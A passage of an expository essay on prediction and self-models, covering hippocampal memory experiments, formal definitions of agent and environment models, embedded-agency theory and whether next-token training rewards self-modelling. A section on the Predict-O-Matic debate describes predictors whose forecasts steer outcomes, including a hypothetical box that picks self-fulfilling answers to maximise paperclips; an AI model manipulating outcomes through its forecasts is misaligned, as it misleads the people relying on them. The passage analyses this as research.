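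There is evidence that such routes exist. In mice, signals from a frontal area inhibit visual cells through one group of inhibitory cells and enhance the visual cells' responses through another. In humans, electrical stimulation that reduced an inhibitory chemical in a visual area made learned associations detectable there again. Neither experiment tested the proposed connections from the hippocampus. It is also unknown whether the same hippocampal cells support both functions.

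Barron and colleagues associate low levels of acetylcholine, a chemical that adjusts how strongly cells respond, with the hippocampal state that supports recall. But they also expect acetylcholine to provide the high precision that recall needs in upper cortical areas. Both could be true if levels differ between regions, and their proposed experiments might help show whether they do.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting the hebbian mistake*, provide a different reason to separate the two functions. Their simulated hippocampus learns from errors, but the errors do not concern future input. Signals from the entorhinal cortex (EC), the main gateway to the hippocampus, reach an area called CA3 by two routes. One is direct, and the other passes through the dentate gyrus and arrives at least 5 milliseconds later. The connection from cell *i* to cell *j* changes by

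$$\Delta W_{ij} \propto \mathrm{EC}_i\,\big(\mathrm{CA3}_j^{\text{late}} - \mathrm{CA3}_j^{\text{early}}\big)$$

Only about 1% of the cells in the simulated dentate gyrus are active at once, so even similar events produce distinct patterns there. The rule trains CA3 to reproduce these patterns by itself.

Zheng and colleagues tested the model on pairs of items, such as A–B, and then on new pairs that reused the first item, such as A–C. They compared it with a version in which CA3 strengthened connections between cells that were active together. With lists of more than 20 pairs, the error-driven version learned faster and retained more of the first list. Its patterns for different pairs also became less alike, while the other version's patterns became more alike.

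Storing similar events as distinct patterns helps someone remember where they parked today without confusing it with yesterday's spot. But predicting what will happen in a new situation usually requires treating similar events alike. An error-driven learning rule can serve either purpose, so its presence in the hippocampus would not show that memory there is a form of prediction.

### When predicting interferes with remembering

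Sherman and Turk-Browne (2020), in *Statistical prediction of the future impairs episodic encoding of the present*, tested whether prediction and memory compete. They showed 30 people a stream of 192 outdoor scenes, each for one second. The scenes came from 12 categories, and no picture appeared twice. Pictures from three predictive categories always came just before one from a particular partner category. For example, a field might follow every beach. Six control categories appeared at random. The participants judged whether each scene contained a manmade object, and nobody told them about the pairs or the later memory test.

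In the test, people recognised 50% of the old pictures and wrongly claimed to recognise 23% of the new ones. They recognised fewer pictures from predictive categories than from control categories (p = 0.027). A preregistered online replication with 64 people found the same difference (p = 0.004). In another experiment, 30 people marked on a timeline when they had seen each picture they recognised. Their average error was 84.5 seconds and was larger for predictive pictures than for controls (p = 0.031).

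The researchers then scanned the brains of 36 people. They trained classifiers, much like the probes used on neural networks, to recognise each category from hippocampal activity recorded before anyone had learned the pairs. While people looked at a beach, the classifiers could detect the upcoming category, "field", better than chance, but not "beach". People whose hippocampal activity indicated the next category more clearly tended to have worse memory for the predictive pictures, relative to controls (r = −0.33, p = 0.047).

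The link between brain activity and memory is less secure than the behavioural effect. A correlation of −0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation between people. The group in the scanner showed no reliable memory deficit on average, and the correlation compared people rather than pictures. Sherman (2026), in *How Prediction of the Future Affects Encoding of the Present*, reports that later recordings from electrodes in the visual cortex showed a trade-off from one picture to the next.

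Poskanzer, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect in *Successful Prediction Is Associated With Enhanced Encoding*. They first had people learn the order of the categories, then asked them to predict the next category while looking at each new picture. In the experiment closest to Sherman and Turk-Browne's, people remembered predictive pictures better than control pictures.

Sherman identifies three differences that might explain the conflict. In the later study, people learned the sequence beforehand, made their predictions deliberately and saw each picture for at least three seconds. According to one theory, the hippocampus alternates between storing new information and retrieving old information. Predicting requires retrieval, so with only one second per picture, there may be no time left to store the details. With three seconds, people could do both. Sherman notes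 that no experiment has yet varied these factors separately.

*Stress drives the hippocampus to prioritize statistical prediction over episodic encoding* (2026) reports that unstressed people remembered predictive pictures better than control pictures the next day, while stressed people did not. Stressed people also remembered predictive pictures worse than unstressed people did. But the effect of stress was not significantly larger for predictive pictures than for control pictures (p = 0.102), so this memory result does not fully support the claim in the title.

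### In what sense the brain unites them

Predicting and remembering could interfere with each other because they share machinery. Sherman and Turk-Browne compare the hippocampus to a driver who uses one foot for both the brake and the accelerator. The driver can't press both pedals at once, but braking and accelerating are still different actions. Similarly, the brain evidence supports the view that recall, imagination and prediction use some of the same structures in different ways, which is a weaker claim than that they are the same mechanism.

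Perception, learning and recall may still share an objective. All three can be described as minimising free energy, but none of these experiments tested whether the brain does this.

The evidence for a shared quantity is mixed. Splitter cells reflect both an animal's past and its next move, as a belief state would. In the picture experiments, only a scene's category helped to predict what came next, so an ideal predictor could discard the other details. Yet people remembered many individual pictures, including ones from the control categories, which predicted nothing. Sherman and Turk-Browne suggest that storing such experiences gives the brain a chance to discover regularities. If so, the brain must store some memories before it can tell what they will help to predict.

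## What a self-model is in mathematical terms

When a language model writes by sampling, its next-token probabilities are already the best possible forecast of the token it will produce. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. Over many draws from those probabilities, with the same preceding text, "yes" comes up about 70% of the time. The average surprise equals the entropy, 0.61 nats, and no other forecast made before the draw could have a lower average.

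This is self-prediction only in a trivial sense, because the probabilities treated as a forecast are the ones that produce the behaviour. The same is true of a loaded die. The match also depends on the sampling software. A common setting that makes text less random squares the probabilities and rescales them, so "Yes" comes up 84% of the time and 0.7 is no longer the right forecast.

Let π(*a* | *h*) be the probability that a system outputs *a* after the history *h*. A system with a model of its own behaviour can, while in *h*, estimate π(*a* | *h*′) for some other history *h*′, which a die cannot do. For example, in the middle of a conversation about the weather, it might estimate how it would answer a question about chess.

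A system might also hold the forecast in a state separate from the one that produces the output. An experimenter could then change the forecast without changing the behaviour. This is impossible in a model that simply samples, because changing the forecast changes what the model writes. The chess program with a small network that predicts the program's search has both features.

### Environment, agent and joint process

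In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) give exact definitions of three things that a predictor could model when a system exchanges actions and observations with its surroundings. The environment channel gives the probabilities of observations for any sequence of actions. The agent channel gives the probabilities of actions for any sequence of observations. The joint process gives the probabilities of the actions and observations that the two channels produce together.

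Each has its own causal states. Two histories *h* and *h*′ share a state under these conditions:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{environment:}\quad & P(O_{t:} \mid A_{t:}, h) = P(O_{t:} \mid A_{t:}, h') \\ \text{agent:}\quad & P(A_{t+1:} \mid O_{t:}, h) = P(A_{t+1:} \mid O_{t:}, h') \\ \text{joint:}\quad & P((A,O)_{t:} \mid h) = P((A,O)_{t:} \mid h') \end{aligned}$$

*A* stands for actions and *O* for observations. The subscript *t:* means everything from step *t* onwards. The agent's actions start at *t* + 1 because the current observation is an input to the next action.

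The environment condition must hold for every sequence of future actions, including ones this agent would never take, and the agent condition must hold for every sequence of observations, including ones this environment would never produce. The joint condition has no inputs to vary, so it covers only what can happen when this agent interacts with this environment. An agent that represented its own agent channel would therefore have a full model of its own behaviour, covering its responses to any sequence of observations. If it represented only the joint process, it could forecast its actions only in situations that can arise from that interaction.

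### An infinite environment and a three-state agent

Baltieri and colleagues use an environment with one hidden bit to show how far the three can differ. The agent has two actions. "Reset" replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After each action, a sensor reads the bit with an error rate that we set to 0.2.

To predict the sensor under any sequence of actions, an observer has to track the probability *p* that the bit is 1. If the next action is "hold", the sensor will read 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*. Each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each reading of 0 divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, one, two and three readings of 1 in a row raise *p* to 0.8, 0.941 and 0.985, and the probability that the next reading is 1 to 0.68, 0.765 and 0.791. This probability rises with every further 1, so each longer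 run leads to a different state, and the environment has infinitely many states. In effect, the state is how many more 1s than 0s the sensor has read since the last reset (including the reading right after it).

The agent is a controller with three modes. In reset mode it resets the bit and moves to first-hold mode. In first-hold mode it holds, then moves to second-hold mode if the sensor reads 1 and back to reset mode if it reads 0. In second-hold mode it holds once more and returns to reset mode.

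The three modes are also the three causal states of the agent channel. They are distinct because they differ in the action after the next one. From reset mode that action is always "hold", from second-hold mode it is always "reset", and from first-hold mode it depends on the reading. Predicting the agent from its observations requires no knowledge of the hidden bit.

The joint process has five states:

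| Mode and recent readings | Probability that the bit is 1 | Next reading is 1 with probability | Mode after a 1 | Mode after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, any readings | irrelevant | 0.50 | First hold | First hold |
| First hold, after a 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | Second hold | Reset |
| First hold, after a 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 | Second hold | Reset |
| Second hold, after 1 and 1 | 0.94 | 0.76 | Reset | Reset |
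| Second hold, after 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Reset | Reset |

The agent never holds more than twice in a row, so the count is bounded, and only nine combinations of mode and count occur. Five of them are in reset mode, where the old bit is about to disappear and the count no longer matters, so the joint model merges those five into one state. The environment model has to keep them separate because it must also predict what the sensor would read if the agent held instead.

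Knowing the environment's states and the agent's states separately is therefore not enough to find the joint states by some simple formula. Baltieri and colleagues prove a more useful relation in the other direction, that the joint model determines how the environment would respond to any actions the agent might take. In the example, the environment model restricted to those actions has six states, the five in the table plus one for actions this agent would never take. The joint model also determines how the agent would respond to any observations the environment might produce. Restricting the agent model to those observations removes nothing here, because the noisy sensor can produce any sequence of readings. If the environment never produced some observation, the joint process would contain no information about how the agent would react to it.

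### A target for probes

Earlier experiments recovered belief states from transformers, but these were beliefs about a source outside the network. Baltieri and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the same methods to look for beliefs about the network itself or about its interaction with its surroundings. Their definitions specify what to look for. If researchers can calculate the causal states of each channel, they can use a probe to test which set the activations follow.

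In the example, a few pairs of histories would be enough to tell the environment, joint and agent models apart. If two histories both end in first-hold mode, one after a 1 and the other after a 0, the environment and joint models separate them, but the agent model does not. If two histories end in reset mode with different counts, only the environment model separates them. A network that forecasts the sensor accurately on the agent's own records might track the joint states without representing what a third hold in a row would do. Baltieri and colleagues warn that researchers could mistake such a compact representation for a model of the environment.

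Finding the states of the agent channel would not prove that an agent has a self-model. The controller's modes are those states, and they determine its behaviour without forecasting it, much as a pendulum's position and speed determine its swing. Better evidence would be a representation of first-hold mode that appears while the agent is in another mode and considering what it would do next. The agent's forecasts should also change when an experimenter alters that representation.

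Baltieri and colleagues leave tests on trained networks to future work. To run such a test, a researcher must know the channel well enough to calculate its states. That is easy for a controller with three modes but hard for a language model, whose agent channel covers its response to every possible text.

### A mixture over whole universes

The definitions specify what an agent would have to know about itself but not how it could learn it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains how an idealised agent could. The paper starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theory of an agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights by Bayes' rule and chooses actions that maximise expected reward. AIXI's hypotheses describe only the environment, whereas each hypothesis in the new theory is a "universe"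 that specifies both how the agent acts and how the environment responds.

Let *w*(λ | *h*) be the weight of universe λ after history *h*. The agent's mixture ρ makes two forecasts, one for its next action *a* and one for the percept *e* that follows (an observation together with a reward):

$$\rho(a \mid h) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda \mid h)\,\lambda(a \mid h), \qquad \rho(e \mid h a) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda \mid h a)\,\lambda(e \mid h a)$$

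Meulemans and colleagues call the first forecast the self-model and the second the environment model. Between the two, the agent updates its weights on its own action:

$$w(\lambda \mid h a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

The update has the same form as the belief update for a hidden Markov model, with universes in place of hidden states. It makes the agent's own action count as evidence about the world.

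Suppose the agent plays one round of a game with another agent that may be similar to it. In one universe, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other, with probability 0.1. The universes start with equal weight, so the self-model gives cooperation a probability of 0.5. If the agent cooperates, the weight of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the forecast that the other player cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, that forecast becomes 0.18.

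In a prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agent then expects 2.46 points from cooperating and 1.72 from defecting. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment would give the other player a 0.5 chance of cooperating whichever move it made itself, so it would expect 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Self-AIXI, an earlier theory, gives the agent a self-model but keeps the two sets of beliefs separate.

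In this example, the agent's uncertainty about itself produces the effect. If it were already sure it was in the first universe, it would learn nothing new from its choice. The other player would cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever the agent chose, and defecting would give the agent a higher payoff.

In the two-box problem, the mistake was to treat one's own choice as evidence, and the remedy was to treat it as an intervention. Meulemans and colleagues reject that remedy. They argue that the agent's decision is an event inside the universe, and that ignoring what it indicates about similar agents makes predictions worse. Whether it is sound to treat the choice as evidence depends on the hypotheses. In the two-box problem, a mixture could include one universe where the chooser knows the prize's location and another where it picks blindly. The weight of the universe where the chooser knows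 the location would fall to zero the first time the chosen box held a frog.

The self-model predicts the agent's actions but does not choose them. The ideal version of the agent ignores it and looks for the policy that earns the most reward according to the environment model. In the game, this agent is certain to cooperate even while its self-model still puts the probability at 0.5. A simpler version plans only one step ahead and assumes that it will act as its self-model predicts from then on. As the self-model learns these improved choices, planning one step beyond them becomes equivalent to planning two steps, then three, and so on. The proof that this process approaches full planning needs an extra condition. Meulemans and colleagues show that this condition fails for mixtures that favour simple universes, and they avoid it by letting the number of planned steps grow over time.

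### What the theory guarantees

The central result about prediction requires a "grain of truth". If ν is the true universe, there must be a constant *C* > 0 such that ρ(*x*) ≥ *C*ν(*x*) for every history *x*, which is the case if ν has positive weight in the mixture. Then, with probability 1, the forecasts of ρ approach those of ν for the whole future:

$$\sup_{k \ge 1}\ \tfrac12 \sum_{x' \text{ of length } k} \big|\rho(x' \mid h_t) - \nu(x' \mid h_t)\big| \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

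Here *h<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's actual history up to time *t*, and *x*′ is a possible continuation. The true universe contains the agent, so the self-model comes to match the agent's real policy, even if the agent keeps learning.

The guarantee applies only to the history that actually occurs. In Baltieri and colleagues' terms, it concerns the joint process and not the agent channel, so the self-model may stay wrong about situations that never arise. The environment model has the same weakness, since an agent might believe that any departure from its routine leads to disaster and so never test that belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any environment, some starting beliefs of this kind make that policy look optimal.

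A grain of truth is also hard to obtain, because the true universe includes an agent whose choices depend on the mixture. Adding the true universe to the mixture changes the agent's forecasts. This may change its choices, in which case the universe we added is no longer the true one. Including every computable universe does not help, because an agent that plans perfectly with that mixture is not computable, so the universe containing it is still outside the mixture.

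The solution uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Given a history *h*, a bit *b* and a number *p*, this oracle answers whether the probability that ρ gives to the next bit being *b* is greater than *p*. The mixture ρ covers programs that can themselves consult the oracle, so the oracle's answers depend on programs that depend on its answers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists, provided the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly *p*. The mixture then includes universes containing agents that use the same mixture.

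This version limits how often a program can consult the oracle for each bit it produces, which rules out planning over an infinite future. An older design, the reflective oracle, has no such limit, but it arbitrarily distributes the probability of programs that never finish. Both designs require all agents to share one oracle, and no real computer could implement either. Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical approximations, such as neural networks, will usually lack a grain of truth. It is an open question how much of the theory would still hold for them.

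### Can an agent fit inside its own head?

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent is part of its environment, so a fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent. That model would have to be as big as the agent, and the paper concludes that "An agent can't fit inside its own head." This objection is about finite agents, so perfect self-prediction by an infinitely powerful agent does not answer it.

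If an agent has 10 bits of memory and uses 4 of them for a self-model, the self-model can be in 16 states and the whole memory in 1,024. The self-model therefore can't record which state the whole memory is in, unless the agent only ever uses 16 or fewer of those 1,024 states.

This argument applies to the agent's changing state, but its program is fixed, and a program can have access to its own complete text. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as input, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own text. The program doesn't need a full copy of itself inside itself, which would need a further copy, and so on. It can store part of its text and use that part twice. The same trick works in English:

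> Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction. Demski and Garrabrant use the same technique, called quining, to describe an agent program and a universe program that refer to each other.

Having the text does not tell a program what it will do. Suppose it tries to find out by simulating its current decision step by step before acting. If the decision takes *T* steps, the simulation alone takes at least *T* steps, and acting on the result takes at least one more:

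$$T \ge T + 1$$

No finite number satisfies this, so the program never acts. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same problem for two agents that each simulate the other. The loop arises only because the simulated decision includes the simulation. A chess program can run its own search on a different position without looping, although this takes as long as playing that position would.

The objection therefore holds for simulating a current decision in full, but a program can still contain a full description of itself. Demski and Garrabrant themselves allow that an agent smaller than the world might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions but work out their consequences only roughly. They call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. An agent with access to its own source code could be uncertain in the same way about what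 that code will do.

A compressed self-model avoids the size problem because it only has to predict the agent's actions, without reproducing the states and computations behind them. A model with three states would predict the three-mode controller perfectly even if the controller ran on a million lines of code. A compressed model also avoids the endless loop, because it predicts from learned patterns in the agent's behaviour without running the agent. Meulemans and colleagues make this point about transformers trained on records of agents that predict one another. The transformer returns a forecast after a fixed amount of computation, however many layers of "I predict that you predict" the behaviour involved. But the forecast may be wrong wherever the compression lost something important.

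Even with compression, an agent that reads its own forecast before acting can change the probability being forecast. Suppose the agent reads a forecast *p* that it will take some action, then takes that action with probability 0.9 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 0.9 would lower the true probability to 0.45, but a forecast of 0.6 is correct, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. An accurate self-model has to find such a fixed point, where the forecast equals the probability that results from reading it.

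Some agents have no fixed point unless the forecaster can answer at random. Meulemans and colleagues describe a program that queries a reflective oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2. The program outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no", so either fixed answer is wrong. The oracle can be consistent only by answering with a fair coin toss, which makes the probability exactly 1/2.

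Complete certainty about one's next action causes a different problem. An agent that is sure it will not take an action gives that action probability zero. Calculating the probability of a result given that action then requires dividing zero by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant note. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring the mixture to give every possible history nonzero probability, which they call a grain of uncertainty. A self-model that leaves some doubt about the next action is therefore more useful to an agent that compares its options by calculating the probable results of each.

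## When training to predict rewards a self-model

Even if a predictor could contain an accurate model of itself, it will reliably learn one only if training rewards having one. Next-token training rewards whatever lowers average surprise on the training data, so it rewards a self-model only if the self-model makes those tokens less surprising on average. Whether it does depends on where the data come from and on the kind of self-model.

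### When the data are already fixed

A weather program trained on old measurements learns to predict temperatures that have already been recorded. Its outputs cannot change those temperatures, so modeling its own effects on the weather could not improve its predictions during training. A base model's training text is fixed in the same way, which is why G. and Lindsey see no incentive for the model to represent the consequences of its outputs.

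A fixed record can still reward a model of the predictor's own processing. Suppose the program's errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 1 degree in half of all months and 3 degrees in the rest. If it has to state the same uncertainty every month, its best choice is √5 ≈ 2.24 degrees. If it can tell from its recent errors which kind of month it is in, its average surprise falls by

$$\ln 2.24 - \tfrac12(\ln 1 + \ln 3) \approx 0.26 \text{ nats}$$

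The program therefore benefits from tracking its own errors even though it influences nothing. The same number may well serve as both a running record of those errors and an estimate of how unsettled the weather is.

### When the data describe the predictor

A predictor may also find facts about itself in its data. The Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary AI from a story by Abram Demski, answers questions about the future. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argues that such a system would look for patterns in information about itself as it would in any other information. It might learn that a machine called the Predict-O-Matic makes accurate forecasts without identifying that machine as itself. John_Maxwell calls such a system a dualist and suspects that a non-dualist system would need special code to locate itself in its model of the world.

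Evan Hubinger disagreed in a comment on the post, arguing that if the data force the system to model itself, it holds the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its model of the Predict-O-Matic. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, so training should merge the two copies. The system would then use its own prediction machinery as its self-model.

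John_Maxwell replied that a file-compression program has no special advantage in compressing its own source code. Hubinger answered that the compression program's method is hand-written, whereas a network like GPT-2 learns nearly everything about how it predicts, so a second copy of that method would make the learned model more complex. Hubinger added that the network would only need to reproduce its outputs, not understand its own weights. John_Maxwell accepted that a network might find its own outputs unusually easy to predict, but denied that it would therefore recognise itself as an entity, just as someone can assume that all staplers work alike without thinking that they are all the same stapler. Hubinger still disagreed when the exchange ended.

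The two positions are partly about different things, because a network can model its own behaviour without identifying itself as the Predict-O-Matic. Reusing the prediction machinery would give it such a model. If asked what the Predict-O-Matic would say about next year's harvest, it could work out its own answer and report that, just as a person might guess a stranger's answer by asking what they would say themselves. Identification would have to lower surprise in some further way, and the simplicity argument doesn't show how it would.

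Merging the copies may also be harder than Hubinger's argument suggests. A transformer runs each layer once per token, so a middle layer cannot run the whole network on another question and then use the result. It could reuse parts of the computation, or the network could write out intermediate steps over several tokens. Predicting the data may not require a detailed self-model either. If the data contain only a few news stories about the system's successes, a rule such as "its forecasts usually come true" would be enough.

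### When forecasts change what happens

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, traced part of the disagreement to the training procedure. Finnveden agreed that a system trained on a fixed set of situations and outcomes would probably remain a dualist. But if its developers let it make forecasts about the real world and later train it on the outcomes, its forecasts can influence those outcomes, and self-fulfilling forecasts score well. John_Maxwell regarded this as closer to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions. Finnveden worried that developers might set up such a loop while believing they were training an ordinary predictor.

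Whether the loop rewards influence depends on how training responds to errors. Imagine a system that publishes the probability *p* that a bank will fail. Worried customers withdraw their money, so the true probability becomes *q* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*. If the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for survival), the expected penalty is

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q) = 0.25 - 0.6\,(p - 0.5)^2$$

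Ordinary gradient descent treats each outcome as fixed. It moves *p* towards *q* and settles at 0.5, where the forecast is correct and the expected penalty is 0.25. A method that tries random changes and keeps the ones that score better would move away from 0.5. At a forecast of 0, the bank fails only 10% of the time, so the expected penalty drops to 0.10. A forecast of 1 does equally well because it makes failure 90% likely. So trial and error rewards forecasts that make the outcome easier to predict, even though these forecasts are slightly wrong. Finnveden noted the same difference between the two kinds of training.

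For this one bank, the system only has to learn a single number, which doesn't require a self-model. A model of its own influence would become useful if it had to choose forecasts for thousands of unfamiliar banks, some with customers who read its forecasts and some without.

Ordinary learning can also drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts, as a simple model by Vanessa Kosoy in the same discussion shows. A learner repeatedly predicts either A or B, choosing each as often as it expects that outcome. If it says "A", A follows 99% of the time. If it says "B", B always follows. The learner assumes that its predictions have no effect and merely estimates how often each outcome occurs. When it says "B" with frequency *f*, the frequency of B becomes

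$$f' = f + 0.01\,(1 - f)$$

If the learner predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time. Its estimate of B's frequency rises, so it predicts B more often, and eventually it always predicts B. Kosoy's result requires only that the learner initially gives some probability to every range of frequencies, so self-fulfilling forecasts are poor evidence of a self-model.

A model of the system as just another object can have a similar effect. A commenter called Bunthut imagined a predictor that has learned about a metal box whose forecasts always come true. Among the forecasts that would come true if made, the box picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. The predictor is the box, but does not need to know this. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how carefully they look after the records, which depends on what the box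 tells them. The predictor works out which self-fulfilling answer the box would give and gives that answer. The answer is therefore correct, and the crude description of the box becomes accurate because the predictor uses it.

### When a model's text enters later training data

Active inference extends the free-energy account of the brain to action, so that a system can reduce surprise either by revising its predictions or by changing the world to match them. Some proponents apply this to language models. People publish text that a model wrote, and the text enters the training data of later models. This feedback is slow because developers train new models only occasionally, but live internet access or continuous training could speed it up. On this view, later models would learn more about themselves, because they would need to represent where the text came from. Training would also favour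 computations that had already influenced the world's text. For example, if a model found a good way to explain a formula, people might repeat the explanation, and the next round of training would reinforce the computation behind it.

The argument is plausible about influence but weaker about self-models. Suppose an earlier model uses a certain word at 40% of opportunities and human writers use it at 10%, and each group wrote half of the training text. A predictor that can tell the two apart lowers its loss by an average of 0.063 nats per opportunity. If the earlier model wrote only 1% of the text, the reduction is 0.003 nats. Recognising model-written text therefore reduces loss more as such text becomes more common. But the predictor only needs to recognise a kind of writer, and its loss would fall just as much if that writer were another company's model.

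Text that a model samples from its current probabilities creates even less pressure. Let *p<sub>v</sub>* be the probability of token *v*, and let ∇ stand for the rate of change with respect to the weights. The average push that training gives to the weights is then proportional to

$$\sum_v p_v \nabla \ln p_v = \sum_v \nabla p_v = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The pushes from different tokens cancel because the model already predicts its own output as well as possible. Training pushes the model in a consistent direction only if the text differs from what the model would now write in the same context. This can happen because an earlier version wrote the text, software changed the probabilities before sampling, or people published only the best results. Much of the feedback in the active-inference argument therefore comes from people's choices about what to keep.

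### When the system acts

A system that chooses actions can improve its forecasts by accounting for those actions. When a robot turns its head, its camera image shifts, and a predictor that receives the turning command can anticipate the shift. The predictor needs to represent the command and its effects, but it does not need to predict which command the robot will choose.

Brains may learn more about themselves because their own activity is part of what they predict. According to one hypothesis, the parts of the cortex that model the world learn by prediction, while other systems use rewards to select actions. The cortex can settle on only one main thought at a time, and predictive learning represents this limit as "awareness", a container that can hold any thought but only one at once. Thinking about an apple then differs from thinking that an apple is on one's mind. The second kind of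 thought can also help to predict behaviour. For example, people often stand up immediately after having standing up on their mind.

Under the hypothesis, this would be a simplified model of the brain's own processing. The word "smile" might last 0.4 seconds, and the brain might not identify it until 0.3 seconds in. Yet people remember hearing it as "smile" from the start. Their self-model merges the order in which the brain reached its interpretation with the order of events in that interpretation. This error almost never matters in daily life, so correcting it would do little to improve the brain's predictions.

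The hypothesis is still a conjecture about how people come to describe their minds as they do. It also depends on a condition that next-token training does not meet directly, because a language model is trained to predict tokens, not its own activations. Representing its internal states therefore helps the model in training only if doing so improves its predictions of the text.

Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, gives a more general argument linking self-models to planning. Living things keep returning to a limited set of characteristic states, such as a normal body temperature. Friston describes this as minimising surprise, or equivalently as gathering evidence for their own existence, which he calls self-evidencing. A virus does this too, so self-evidencing doesn't require a self-model. But a system that predicts the consequences of its actions needs a model that extends into the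 future, so that it can compare the outcomes of different actions. Friston argues that agency and self become part of how such a system selects its actions.

He adds that a concept of self requires a contrast with something else. In a world full of similar creatures, a system has to work out whether it or another creature caused what it senses. Other creatures also respond to what they expect it to do. A chess player who has left a piece undefended might move quickly and act relaxed, because hesitating could alert the opponent. To choose this bluff, the player needs a model of how they appear to the opponent.

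Friston's main concern is consciousness, but we can assess the argument about planning separately. To compare possible actions, a planner needs a model of how the world would respond to each one. It doesn't always need to predict its own choices, because it can search every sequence of actions. With two actions available at each of ten steps, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 sequences. If the planner can predict what it will do after the first step, it only has to compare two. A model of its own behaviour therefore helps a planner most when a full search would take too much computation.

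In *Cognitive Systems, Predictive Processing, and the Self*, Rupert (2021) argues against explaining the self by prediction-error minimisation alone. For Rupert, the self is the whole integrated set of mechanisms that work together in changing combinations to produce a person's intelligent behaviour. An edge-detecting mechanism is part of the self because it contributes to many kinds of behaviour, while a tool with a single use normally is not.

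Some of these mechanisms do not seem to work by correcting predictions. Someone who opens a random library book cannot have useful expectations about every possible sentence, so the brain presumably has to build its interpretation from features of the print. A person who believes the sun goes round the earth can revise their whole picture after a single explanation, whereas learning from errors usually takes many examples. Finally, Rupert holds that conscious reasoning is a single stream, but predictive processing needs two, a prediction and an input to compare with it.

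Rupert presents reading and sudden changes of belief as empirical challenges to a purely predictive account, but does not claim to prove that such an account could never meet them. He considers the problem of conscious reasoning apparently insoluble for it, and concludes that a theory of the self needs a different basis. However, he leaves the free-energy principle aside, so the paper is not a direct reply to Friston. He also asks what makes up a self, not what leads a system to model itself. A brain with many kinds of mechanism could still learn a self-model through prediction.

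### What theorems about internal models leave out

Two theorems bear on whether any capable system must contain a self-model. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved a result often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The best regulators, in their sense, keep an outcome as steady as possible, which they measure by how low its entropy is. They proved that the simplest of these regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. A thermostat that turns the heating on whenever the room is cold, and off whenever it is warm, meets this condition. "Model" here means only that the system's state determines the regulator's response, so the thermostat does not have to predict the temperature or represent itself.

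Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2025 about agents that can pursue many different goals over several steps. If such an agent succeeds nearly as often as possible, an outsider can use its choices to estimate how the environment responds to actions. For example, suppose pressing a button turns on a light 70% of the time, and the agent bets on whether ten presses will produce more than *k* successes. A good agent bets "yes" up to *k* = 6 and "no" from *k* = 7, from which we can estimate that the chance of success is about 0.7. The estimates become more accurate as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often. The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead.

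The model that the outsider recovers gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. It does not predict which action the agent will choose. In Baltieri and colleagues' terms, it describes the environment channel, not the agent channel. The outsider can infer this model from the agent's choices, but that does not show that the agent consults a separate model of the world when it chooses.

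An agent's own body can be part of its environment. A delivery robot planning a long route, for example, must account for its battery, which could run out on the way. The theorem would then apply to the battery as it does to the road. The robot could model its battery very well and still have no representation of its own decision process.

### A small network with and without control

In *From Prediction to Self*, Evan Ye (2026), an independent researcher, tested some of these conditions on a recurrent network with fewer than 100,000 parameters. The network kept a state of 192 numbers, which it updated with every input. Most of the experiments used artificial signals made of waves and noise, and one set of results came from a chaotic signal. Nearly all the reported figures come from a single run.

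In one experiment, the network's state determined its actions, which came in bursts and altered part of the signal two steps later. A control version replaced these actions with random ones that had the same average, variability and persistence over time. Ye added a training loss to make each network's state indicate whether a burst was under way. A classifier could then read this from the state with 95.3% accuracy in the network that controlled its actions and 91.9% in the control. After Ye removed the added loss and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps, accuracy was 94.9% in the network that controlled its actions and 53.9%, close to chance, in the control.

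Ye concludes that a self-representation lasts only if it helps a system predict its input. But Ye froze the networks' weights during those 5,000 steps, and a training loss affects a network only by changing its weights, so removing the loss could not have made a network forget. The control's earlier score might have been high because training was still adjusting the classifier to each new burst. The other network's state determined its actions, so that state was bound to carry some information about them. The signal was more stable in the network with control, but the result doesn't show that it lasted because it helped prediction.

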